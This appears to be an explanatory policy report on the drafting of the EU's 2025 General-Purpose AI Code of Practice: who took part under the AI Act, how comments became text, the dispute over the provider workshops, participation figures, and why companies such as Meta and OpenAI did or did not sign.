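# Who Should Shape a Voluntary Code for Frontier AI Developers: Industry, Civil Society, Scientists and Governments

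## What is a voluntary AI code, and why does it matter who writes it?

A voluntary AI code is a published set of promises by companies that develop AI models. They might promise, for example, to document their models, test them for dangerous abilities, or respect copyright when gathering training data. No law compels them to sign. The most detailed example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

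Signing the Code is optional, and signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's guidance. Yet a company that doesn't sign must still show that it obeys the AI Act, and the Commission expects it to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code. The Code thus becomes a yardstick even for companies that reject it, which gives its writers a large say in what the law requires in practice. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) called the Code key to the Act's implementation and noted the heated discussions around it.

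### The duties in the AI Act and the Code's three chapters

The Code concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. A provider is a company or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A downstream company builds its own product on a provider's model.

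The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That much computation is typical for a model with about a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. There are exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computation its training took.

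Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this class once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute than 10²⁵ operations.

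Where that threshold is set affects who has a stake in the Code. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts responsible for the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, a text written for a few very large developers could apply to many smaller ones.

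The duties are short. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists those for all providers, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists those for models with systemic risk. The Code addresses these duties through twelve commitments in three chapters, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists.

| Duty in the AI Act | Who owes it | Detail in the Code |
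|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities; give downstream companies the information they need | All providers, except those of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk | Transparency chapter: one commitment, with a standard form |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs | All providers | Copyright chapter: one commitment |
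| Publish a summary of the content used for training | All providers | None: the AI Office provides a template |
| Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter: ten commitments |

Much of the substance is in the right-hand column. Article 55 covers the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in one sentence. Under the Code, a signatory identifies the risks through a structured process, develops scenarios for each, runs evaluations, estimates the risk, and then decides by its own criteria whether the risk is acceptable and whether to go ahead. It must send the AI Office a report on this process before the model reaches the market. The drafters chose those steps and left each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, which other drafters might have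 fixed in the text.

The legislature listed the training summary's level of detail among the subjects for a code, but the Commission wrote the summary template itself, and every provider must use it, including those that haven't signed the code. Choosing a template instead of a code therefore determined both who wrote the requirements and whether companies could decline them.

### Who may take part under Article 56

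Lawyers call this kind of arrangement co-regulation, in which a law sets the duties and affected parties help write the detail under public supervision. Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing-up of codes. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must also aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

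Paragraph 3 uses different wording for different groups of participants. The AI Office "may invite" all providers, along with the relevant national authorities, to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, industry, academia and others, including downstream companies and independent experts, "may support the process". Neither phrase gives anyone a right to be invited or heard. But helping to draw up a text is plainly more than supporting a process, and the legislature kept the stronger wording for public authorities and the companies that bear the duties. The wording for outsiders is weaker still in the Act's preamble. In Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 116*, a law firm's copy of the passage, the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society.

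Paragraph 4 gives outsiders more to rely on. It requires the AI Office and the Board to aim for codes that give proper weight to the needs and interests of everyone with a stake, "including affected persons". Paragraph 3 does not mention affected persons. The law therefore protects their interests in the finished text without offering them a place in the drafting, so somebody else has to speak for them.

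Critics of the drafting sometimes read more into Article 56 than it contains. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* says Article 56 calls for the "involvement of all interested parties", but that phrase does not appear in the article. The complaint that outsiders had too little access may still be valid, but it needs a different basis.

The verbs also may not constrain the AI Office much. For a second code, on marking AI-generated content, the European Commission invited civil society organisations and academic experts to "participate in the drawing-up" alongside providers, though that code rests on Article 50, which has no list of participants. Article 56 also does not specify who writes the code. For the 2025 Code, the AI Office gave the job to the 13 experts known as the Chairs, although paragraph 3 mentions independent experts only among those who may support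 the process.

The later paragraphs cover what happens after a code is drafted. Signatories report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done, with allowance for smaller firms. The Commission assesses whether the code covers the legal duties and publishes its assessment, and the AI Office encourages revisions as standards emerge. The article required a code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If none was final by 2 August, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules of its own. Providers therefore had a reason to help write the voluntary code, since they might otherwise have faced compulsory rules they had not helped to write.

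### What a signature does in law

The Code's legal effect is narrower than many descriptions suggest. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance.

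Under a presumption of conformity, the regulator presumes that a company complies and needs grounds to conclude otherwise. A signatory of the Code has an accepted way to show that it complies, but the Commission may still find its evidence insufficient. The Code's own objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

Commentators often confuse the two. MediaLaws attributes "a presumption of compliance" to the Code, and *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, on the widely used reference site EU Artificial Intelligence Act, refers to a "presumption of conformity". The European Union settled the question in July 2026 by amending the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A recital in the regulation states that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The regulation also ended the Commission's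 power to give the Code general validity across the EU by implementing act.

The Code counts for more in day-to-day supervision. The European Commission intends to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may lower a fine if they have done so. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose them since 2 August 2026. Companies that have not signed the Code must report their measures to the AI Office. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

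The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright separately.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code's influence over companies that refuse to sign it therefore comes from how the Commission enforces the Act, and a court could weaken that influence. But a company that wants to release a model next month has to satisfy the AI Office long before any judge considers the matter. Companies also had no alternative text to follow when the Code appeared, because the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose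 models.

### Company policies, pledges and codes backed by law

Some AI codes have no basis in statute. Several developers publish their own safety policies, which describe the tests they will run and the results that would make them hold a model back. Each company writes its own policy, can rewrite it, and judges for itself whether it has complied. Other codes are pledges between companies and governments, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers agreed with the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. A company that breaks such a pledge risks embarrassment and perhaps political trouble, but no regulator can fine it for the breach.

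The EU Code is one of a smaller group of codes backed by law. The code on AI-generated content is another, and the European Commission again plans to focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to it. Outsiders have their strongest claim to be heard on codes like these, because a law-backed code helps to define a duty that a firm owes to the public, while a company policy records what one firm intends to do.

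The boundaries are not strict, though. Under the Code's first safety commitment, each signatory must write its own safety and security framework, so a company policy becomes part of how a public law is implemented. The Code may also have influence beyond Europe. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter might indicate which norms will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

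### Industry, civil society, scientists and governments

Four broad groups have sought a part in writing such codes, and each has internal disagreements. Industry includes the providers, who must carry out the commitments and know their models best. It also includes downstream companies, which depend on providers for documentation and can lodge a complaint against them under the Act. A commitment to disclose more about a model burdens the provider but helps the firms that build on it. Providers also differ from one another, since a small open-source developer is exempt from duties that apply to the maker of a leading commercial model.

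Civil society means non-profit groups that speak for public interests. Some work on fundamental rights or consumer protection and worry about discrimination or surveillance. Others work on AI safety and worry about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Because a code has limited space and drafting time, these groups compete over which harms it should put first. Rightsholders, the authors, publishers and others who own works that may be used as training data, often side with these groups against providers. But many rightsholders are businesses with money at stake, and a copyright commitment that satisfies them may do nothing for a safety group.

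Scientists and other independent experts bring knowledge that does not depend on a provider's goodwill. But because their disciplines differ, a computer scientist who measures dangerous capabilities and a copyright lawyer will disagree about what a precise rule looks like. Independence is also a matter of degree. The Chairs of the safety chapter, for example, described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

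Governments have several roles in the process. The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code and now supervises the companies that signed it. The member states sit on the AI Board, which assessed codes jointly with the AI Office until July 2026. Since the amendment, the Commission assesses them and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

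## Who took part in drafting the European code, and how did their comments become text?

The AI Office admitted about 1,000 people to the drafting of the Code, but only the 13 Chairs wrote it. The others commented through online meetings, polls and long forms, and the Chairs then decided what to change.

Laura Caroli wrote in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the AI Office initially leaned towards drafting the code behind closed doors but changed course after "substantive public and political pressure". Article 56 would have allowed a closed process, so the Office opened the drafting by choice and could set the terms on which people joined.

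### The July 2024 call and its admission rules

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened two ways to take part. One was a public consultation, in which companies, non-profits, academics and public authorities could answer questions and attach their own material without having to be admitted first. The AI Office promised to base the first draft on the answers. The other was to apply to join the Plenary, the assembly that would comment on each draft. Applications closed on 25 August, less than four weeks later and during the European summer holidays. The AI Office paid neither the participants nor the Chairs.

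The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* required every organisation that applied to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of organisations that seek to influence EU policy. It also set separate conditions for each type of applicant.

| Applicant | Link to the EU | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Existing or planned operations, such as a model on the EU market, or a model released elsewhere plus genuine steps towards an EU office or legal representative | Their own assessment, with proof, that they meet the Act's definition of a provider |
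| Downstream companies and other industry bodies | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the Code, shown for example by a mission statement or track record |
| Academics, independent experts and related expert organisations | None | Expertise in at least one subject of the Code, such as publications, academic posts or research projects |
| Civil society and rightsholders' organisations | An establishment or physical presence in the EU | A legitimate interest, and proof that they represent the group the Code will affect |

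The conditions were stricter for non-profits and rightsholders' organisations than for companies. Non-profits had to be present in the EU already and to document whom they represented, whereas a company could qualify with plans to enter the EU market and could speak for itself alone. The AI Office advised organisations that represented only themselves, including individual rightsholders, to work through a larger body.

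The AI Office justified the presence rule by the purpose of the AI Act, which regulates the EU's internal market. It argued that the Code would affect these organisations only if they were present in the EU. That argument is weaker for systemic risks, since a group in Nairobi or Toronto may have just as much to say about large-scale harm from a model used worldwide. Such a group could still apply on the basis of its expertise, because those applicants needed no link to the EU.

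People affected by AI had no category of their own. They could take part only as experts or through an organisation that represented them.

All the major technology companies took part in drafting the code, according to CSIS. Coulter reported for Reuters that the non-profits that applied included the digital-rights group Access Now, the Future of Life Institute and Mozilla. The AI Office also invited observers, including national AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO.

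### Three drafts and a missed deadline

The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). At that point the AI Office planned three rounds of comments and a final text in April 2025, but the work took about three months longer.

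| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The call for participants and the consultation open |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off Plenary |
| 23 October 2024 | First provider workshop |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with comments due by 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline passes without a final text |
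| 2 and 3 July 2025 | Last provider workshop and joint closing event |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the final Code |

The timeline on the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page shows that providers met the Chairs three weeks before the first draft appeared. The working groups first discussed the text in the week after its publication. Providers could therefore raise concerns while the Chairs were still deciding what to put in the draft. Other participants could influence it only through their answers to the consultation.

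Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an article on a technology trade association's blog, put the period at ten days, which is accurate only in working days, and questioned how the experts could take account of hundreds of responses before the next draft. The Chairs received 354 written submissions and published a second draft three weeks after the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

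Participants had longer to comment on the second draft, nearly four weeks, but that period included Christmas and New Year. Written comments were due on 15 January, but the AI Office had scheduled the governance group's meeting for 16 January and the copyright discussion for 17 January, so participants in those two meetings had to finish their written comments before the discussion.

The European Commission had expected the third draft in mid-February, but it appeared on 11 March. It reached participants without notice, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, and they based the report on interviews with insiders and on leaked lobbying papers. Participants had 19 days to respond. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the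 Commission described this as the last drafting round and said it expected a final Code in May.

After the legal deadline had passed, the AI Office confirmed that the Code would appear "by August", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's blog post *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August*. The third draft was the last on which the whole Plenary could submit written comments. STM, an association of academic publishers, reported in its bulletin *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content* that the AI Office meanwhile held bilateral talks with providers to win their support. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in this period. A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) shows that the AI Board met on 30 June, shortly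 before the last workshop and the closing event.

The drafting was secretive in these last months, though critics sometimes exaggerated how secretive. All three drafts contained copyright measures, and participants had commented on them. Yet *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, by CAIDP, a research group that belonged to the Plenary, described the copyright provisions as text that nobody had circulated during the nine months of drafting. Rightsholders had still not seen the revised wording by late June.

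### Meetings of 300 people

The Plenary had four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and the internal governance of providers. Participants could join as many as they liked. MediaLaws put each group at about 300 members, or about 1,200 in total, which suggests that some of the roughly 1,000 participants joined more than one.

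The organisers limited speaking time because so many people were on each video call. Participants applied for a slot in advance, and about ten spoke at each meeting. In *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the European Commission promised that the speakers would be a "balanced set of stakeholders". Each of the four groups met once in the November round, so about 40 people from the whole Plenary had a chance to speak.

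The others could submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool that lets users vote for the questions they want answered. The AI Office normally took the ten questions with the most votes, although some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Voting favours concerns that many participants share, so it works badly for technical objections that only a few specialists understand, which can matter a great deal in a text about model evaluation.

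The Chairs also ran polls during the meetings to see how many participants preferred one option to another, but participants had little opportunity to argue with each other. They could not unmute themselves, and they had no chat, only emojis to show support or disapproval. If a model developer called a copyright measure unworkable, a publisher in the same meeting could not reply unless the organisers had already given the publisher a speaking slot. This made it difficult for participants to "find common ground", as the call had asked them to do.

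In each round, providers also met the Chairs in workshops closed to other participants. The AI Office justified this by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code. Civil society had one workshop of its own, after the third draft. The AI Office promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with the whole Plenary, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said in spring 2025 that participants had not received them.

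The European Commission's questions and answers on the final Code give a total of 40 workshops but do not separate them by type, so readers cannot tell how the Chairs divided their time between providers and everyone else.

### The feedback forms

Participants could comment at greater length in writing. On the form for the first draft, the European AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they gave each measure one of four ratings, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could then explain the rating, suggest an improvement and propose a key performance indicator (KPI), a figure that would help show whether a company was keeping its commitment.

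Participants could write up to 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words) for each answer on transparency or copyright, and up to 500 characters (about 80 words) for each answer on the list of systemic risks or on risk assessment. Those who needed more space could upload a document at the end.

The ratings recorded how much participants wanted a measure changed, but not in which direction. A company that found a measure too strict and a non-profit that found it too weak could both answer that it needed substantial editing. The Chairs therefore could not settle disagreements by counting ratings and had to rely on the explanations, which were shortest on some of the most technical questions.

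The AI Office asked providers several extra questions, including which items of documentation would cost them most and which they would prefer not to make public. In the transparency section, it did not ask downstream companies which items they most needed, although the documentation is partly for their benefit. Those companies could raise the point in the general boxes, but the Chairs could not easily compare such answers with the providers' costs.

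Each organisation could submit only one form, however many people it had in the working groups, and a contact person had to gather their views. The AI Office kept the answers confidential and discarded forms from anyone it had not admitted.

### How the Chairs turned comments into text

The call gave the Chairs the task of "synthesising" the comments. The final Code was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" and put the law into practice convincingly. The Plenary had no vote, and the Chairs had no formula for weighing the comments against each other.

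The Chairs could not always find the answer in the law either. Marcelin and Apraxine noted that on copyright, rightsholders wanted strict technical measures, providers wanted more freedom, and the law was uncertain enough to accommodate both. In such cases the Chairs had to choose for themselves, despite the large number of comments.

Some comments may have reached the drafters in condensed form. The AI Office hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the process. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that these contractors reviewed or summarised written input. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that all three had ties to companies that develop models. Wavestone, for example, helped French firms adopt a Microsoft AI product. A professor of public management consulted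 for the investigation called such ties potentially problematic but not automatically a conflict of interest. The investigation's report contains no example of a summary that distorted a comment.

KPIs are one of the few subjects that an outsider can follow from the form to the final text. The AI Office invited participants to propose a KPI for each measure in the first draft. The Chairs put preliminary examples into the second draft but dropped KPIs entirely from the final Code. MediaLaws reports that the Commission accepted the omission in its assessment because implementation was at an early stage and the companies differed in their capacities.

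Other changes are harder to trace to a comment. The Chairs reorganised the second draft around objectives, commitments and measures. They reduced the third to 18 commitments and added a standard documentation form, and the final Code has 12 commitments. The Commission said in general terms that the improvements came from feedback. Because the AI Office kept the feedback forms confidential, outsiders can compare a comment with the next draft only if the participant has published it, as the trade group The App Association (2024) did with its response to the first draft. Even a close match is not enough to show that a comment led to a change, since several participants may have asked for the same thing and the Chairs may have had their own reasons.

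### How many people took part, and from which groups?

Published figures for the number of participants range from nearly 1,000 to more than 1,400. The lower figure comes from the kick-off. The European Commission's process page from March 2025 gives both "nearly 1000" and "more than 1000", probably because of rounding and late arrivals. The figure of nearly 400 in Corporate Europe Observatory's report is a count of organisations. One organisation could send several people, and academics and other experts took part as individuals.

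The figure of 1,400 is harder to explain. In its questions and answers, the European Commission includes the member states on the AI Board in this total, but they cannot account for the extra 400 because the Commission's announcements of the second and third drafts had already included member-state representatives and observers among "around 1000 stakeholders".

More likely, the larger figure covers everyone who has taken part since July 2024, including those who answered the consultation. Roughly 1,000 participants and 430 submissions add up to about 1,430, although this counts twice anyone who did both. This explanation would also account for why Marcelin and Apraxine give the figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round of drafting, which began with the consultation. The Commission has not confirmed it. About 1,000 is the safer figure for the Plenary itself.

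According to CSIS, academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of the participants at the kick-off. Industry made up 21% and model providers 4%, though it is unclear whether the 21% includes the providers. That leaves at most about 12% for civil society, rightsholders and everyone else.

The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of non-profits, gives a very different breakdown in its statement *Democracy and Electoral Processes*. It puts civil society at 11% of participants and industry at nearly half. EPD gives no source for these percentages and does not explain what it counted.

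If CSIS's breakdown is correct, EPD's industry share cannot be right for the kick-off. Leaving out the individual experts and counting only people who represented an organisation would not produce EPD's figure either, because less than a third of the participants would remain, and industry's 21% of the total would be well over half of them. EPD may have counted organisations instead of people, or the participants at a later stage. Until somebody identifies what EPD counted, the 11% should not serve as evidence of how small civil society's share was.

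Because nobody voted, a group's share of the participants is weak evidence of its influence. Caroli made this point at the time of the first draft, when she predicted that the most important exchanges would take place in the provider workshops. Both sides have still cited such percentages in their complaints. The Disruptive Competition Project argued that a 4% share put model developers at a disadvantage, while EPD said civil society was marginalized.

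### What the number of feedback forms can show

Further figures come from a request for access to documents. In December 2025 a researcher studying participation in EU policymaking asked the Commission for records of the drafting, including participants' feedback. In February 2026 the Commission described the types of documents it held and asked the researcher to choose 15. The researcher objected that this was far too few and sent a revised request with an approximate number for each type.

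| Feedback form | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One form for the whole text | 354 | – | – |
| General form | – | 229 | 158 |
| Form for working group 2 (risk assessment) | – | 150 | 107 |

Two of the researcher's figures agree with the Commission's announcements. The 354 forms on the first draft match the number the Commission published in December 2024, and the request lists 427 answers to the consultation, which the Commission had rounded to almost 430. This agreement is a reason to trust the researcher's other numbers, though they are approximate.

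The counts in the table fall from 354 to 158, but only those for the second and third drafts are comparable. The form for the first draft covered every part of the text. The second and third drafts each had a general form and at least one separate form for a working group, so a participant interested only in risk assessment may have skipped the general one. Between the second and third drafts, general forms fell by 31% and forms for working group 2 by 29%.

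Two similar declines suggest that written participation fell in early 2025, but the cause is unclear from the numbers. Participants had 27 days for the second draft and 19 for the third, so some may have run out of time or staff. Others may have been satisfied, joined a collective response, or lost faith in the process. Reporters Without Borders walked out, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

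The number of forms also does not show how many people contributed. One form might give the views of a single academic or of a trade association with hundreds of members. Dividing 354 forms by 1,000 participants would understate how many people contributed, because colleagues from one organisation shared a form. Adding up the forms on a single draft could count some respondents twice, because the same organisation could complete both the general form and the one for working group 2.

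The forms in the table add up to 998, while the European Commission reports more than 1,600 written submissions. Forms from the other three working groups, which the researcher did not request, could explain the difference. The consultation answers could also explain at least part of it, if the Commission included them in its total.

Most importantly for judging the process, the numbers do not show which groups stopped sending written comments. A 30% fall spread evenly across all participants would mean something different from one concentrated among small non-profits. A provider that sent no form could also still speak to the Chairs in a workshop. The AI Office should be able to identify the groups from its own records, because respondents to the first draft chose one of eleven categories, with separate ones for providers, civil society and rightsholders.

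## How much say should the companies that will sign have?

Providers met the Chairs privately in every round of drafting. Lawyers writing for the technology industry wanted providers to have more influence, while campaign groups thought they already had too much. Providers deserve a large role on technical questions because they know things about their models that outsiders can't easily find out. Their power to refuse to sign is a weaker reason for giving way to them, since the AI Act binds them whether they sign or not.

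### The case for a large role

Before the drafting began, two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, Padova and Thess (2024), made the industry's case in *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper for the technology trade association CCIA. They wanted the AI Office to treat providers' comments separately from everyone else's and give them more weight. They pointed out that few companies develop general-purpose models. Those companies have practical experience that the AI Office lacked, since it had opened only in May 2024 and had yet to fill many of its planned 140 posts.

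They also argued that influence should match responsibility. Providers have to carry out the measures, and Article 56 gives them a stronger role than outsiders. But the article also protects the interests of affected persons, so its wording doesn't determine how much weight each comment deserves.

The case for involving companies because of what they know is strongest when deciding how detailed the code should be. A vague code gives companies little guidance, but a very detailed one may not suit the different ways they work and may soon be out of date. Padova and Thess wanted the drafters to choose the level of detail separately for each duty, with providers closely involved. A provider can tell the Chairs, for example, that a proposed test takes months to run or no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one.

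Their last argument was that companies might ignore a code they disliked and rely on their own compliance methods. They cited the codes of conduct under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Six years after that law took effect, regulators had approved only two transnational codes and six national ones, and legal observers blamed the cost and the slow procedure. This is a good reason to keep the drafting process efficient, but weaker evidence for giving companies more control over the text, since an association of cloud companies had submitted one of the two transnational codes.

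After the first draft appeared, the same two lawyers wrote a commentary for IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. They objected that providers made up only about 4% of participants and warned against "falsely equating all views". Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. But a small share is to be expected when anyone can take part and few companies make the product.

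The IAPP commentary also shows the limits of the argument from knowledge. It complained that the AI Office's consultation had gone beyond the Code's proper scope by raising third-party audits and checks on customers' identities. Providers can say what an audit would cost and which secrets it might expose. But whether outsiders should check a company's safety claims is a question about trust, on which that company has no special authority.

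Companies may also exaggerate technical difficulties. Nemitz and Oueslati recalled that Google once said it could not handle takedowns under the EU's right to erasure, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They added that car makers have repeatedly called new emission limits excessive and then met them. These selected cases don't show how often such warnings prove correct, but they are a good reason for drafters to ask for evidence when a company calls a measure unworkable, and to let someone outside the company examine that evidence.

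### The dispute over the provider workshops

Outsiders had little chance to examine what providers told the Chairs in the workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) said that providers should be able to discuss the Code directly with the Chairs, as well as take part in the working groups, because the Code is addressed to them. The Chairs would ask guiding questions, some based on the providers' answers to the consultation.

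The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule is useful because an engineer is more likely to admit a weakness in a company's safety tests if competitors and journalists can't attach the company's name to it. The rest of the Plenary was supposed to learn the substance from high-level minutes.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, relying partly on anonymous sources, described the workshops as privileged access. They reported that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the invitation list, which implies a total of slightly more than 30 companies. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as European developers such as Mistral AI. It shows whom the AI Office invited, but not who attended or changed the Chairs' minds. The large American share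 is unsurprising because many leading developers are American.

The allegation about the minutes is more serious. If the groups' sources are right that participants never received them, a publisher could not have known that a provider had called a copyright measure impossible, so it could not have given the Chairs a reply.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which offered providers workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. Regnier's quoted reply did not address the minutes.

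Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office had also admitted civil society without any legal duty to do so. That seems a fair defence of holding separate meetings, but it does not justify keeping their content from the Plenary. The AI Office could have published the providers' objections without names, along with the Chairs' answers, and still protected the companies' confidences.

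The contacts in the last weeks are harder to defend. Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that a few US companies saw the latest draft when other participants could not. By then the Chairs had held several rounds of technical discussion, and the Commission wanted signatures.

### Why a company signs: an illustration

One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters would offer them "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that some people in the EU had made signatures the "currency" of the Code's success, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign.

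An invented example shows how this bargaining works. Suppose three companies will each sign the Code if following it costs no more than proving compliance another way. Following the Code costs all three the same amount, which rises as the Code gets stricter. They differ only in what the alternative would cost them. Company A has few compliance staff, so it would struggle to build and defend its own method. Company C has a large legal department and safety procedures that it could present to the regulator.

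| Company | Cost of refusing if no law applies | Cost of proving compliance another way under a binding law | Strictest Code it would sign under that law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €3 million | €10 million | One costing €10 million |
| B | €2 million | €6 million | One costing €6 million |
| C | €1 million | €3 million | One costing €3 million |

If the drafters insist on all three signatures, the Code can cost no more than €3 million, because C will reject anything more expensive, even though A and B would have accepted a much stricter text. If the drafters will settle for two signatures, they can write a Code that costs €6 million. The Code's cost is capped at the lowest limit among the companies whose signatures the drafters consider essential.

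Without a law, a company that refuses to sign faces only bad publicity and perhaps the loss of some customers. A code that all three will sign can then cost at most €1 million. A binding law raises that limit to €3 million, because C must then spend money on compliance even if it refuses to sign. The regulator can raise the limit further, without changing the Code, by examining C's own method more closely. If the cost of defending that method rises to €5 million, C will sign a Code costing up to €5 million.

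A missing signature also does less damage when a law backs the code. If C refuses to sign the EU Code, it must still meet its duties under the AI Act, whereas a company that refuses to sign a pure pledge has promised nothing. The drafters can therefore write the €6 million Code for A and B and leave C to prove its compliance separately.

In practice the drafters don't know these figures, and every company has a reason to understate its limit. Company A would pay €10 million, but it gains if the Chairs believe it will refuse to sign at €3 million. A threat to refuse is therefore poor evidence of what a company would accept. An itemised estimate of one measure's cost is more useful, because the Chairs can compare it with other companies' estimates and ask an independent specialist to check it.

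The illustration leaves out that companies face different costs under the same text and also consider politics and lawsuits. Nemitz and Oueslati, for instance, predicted that American courts might treat failure to follow the Code as negligence. If they are right, refusing to sign costs US companies more than the AI Act alone would suggest.

### Who signed in 2025, and who refused

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said it created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). His second reason fits the illustration, because a company may find it cheaper to comply with the law alone if the Code demands more than the law does.

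OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion. It saw the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral AI also agreed to sign, although it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act. The Commission declined to postpone the Act, and a company that dislikes a law can still prefer the easiest way to comply with it.

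By 1 August, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission had accepted a Code without Meta's signature, so the final text was not limited to what Meta would accept.

Threats to refuse may still have influenced earlier drafts. Google had cast doubt on its participation, then signed. It may have been bluffing, or the changes that companies won in the third draft may have made the Code acceptable. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

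Accounts of Meta's earlier position also differ. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the Code changed significantly. Drafters have a reason to make concessions if a company's refusal is conditional, but they gain nothing by conceding if it will refuse any text.

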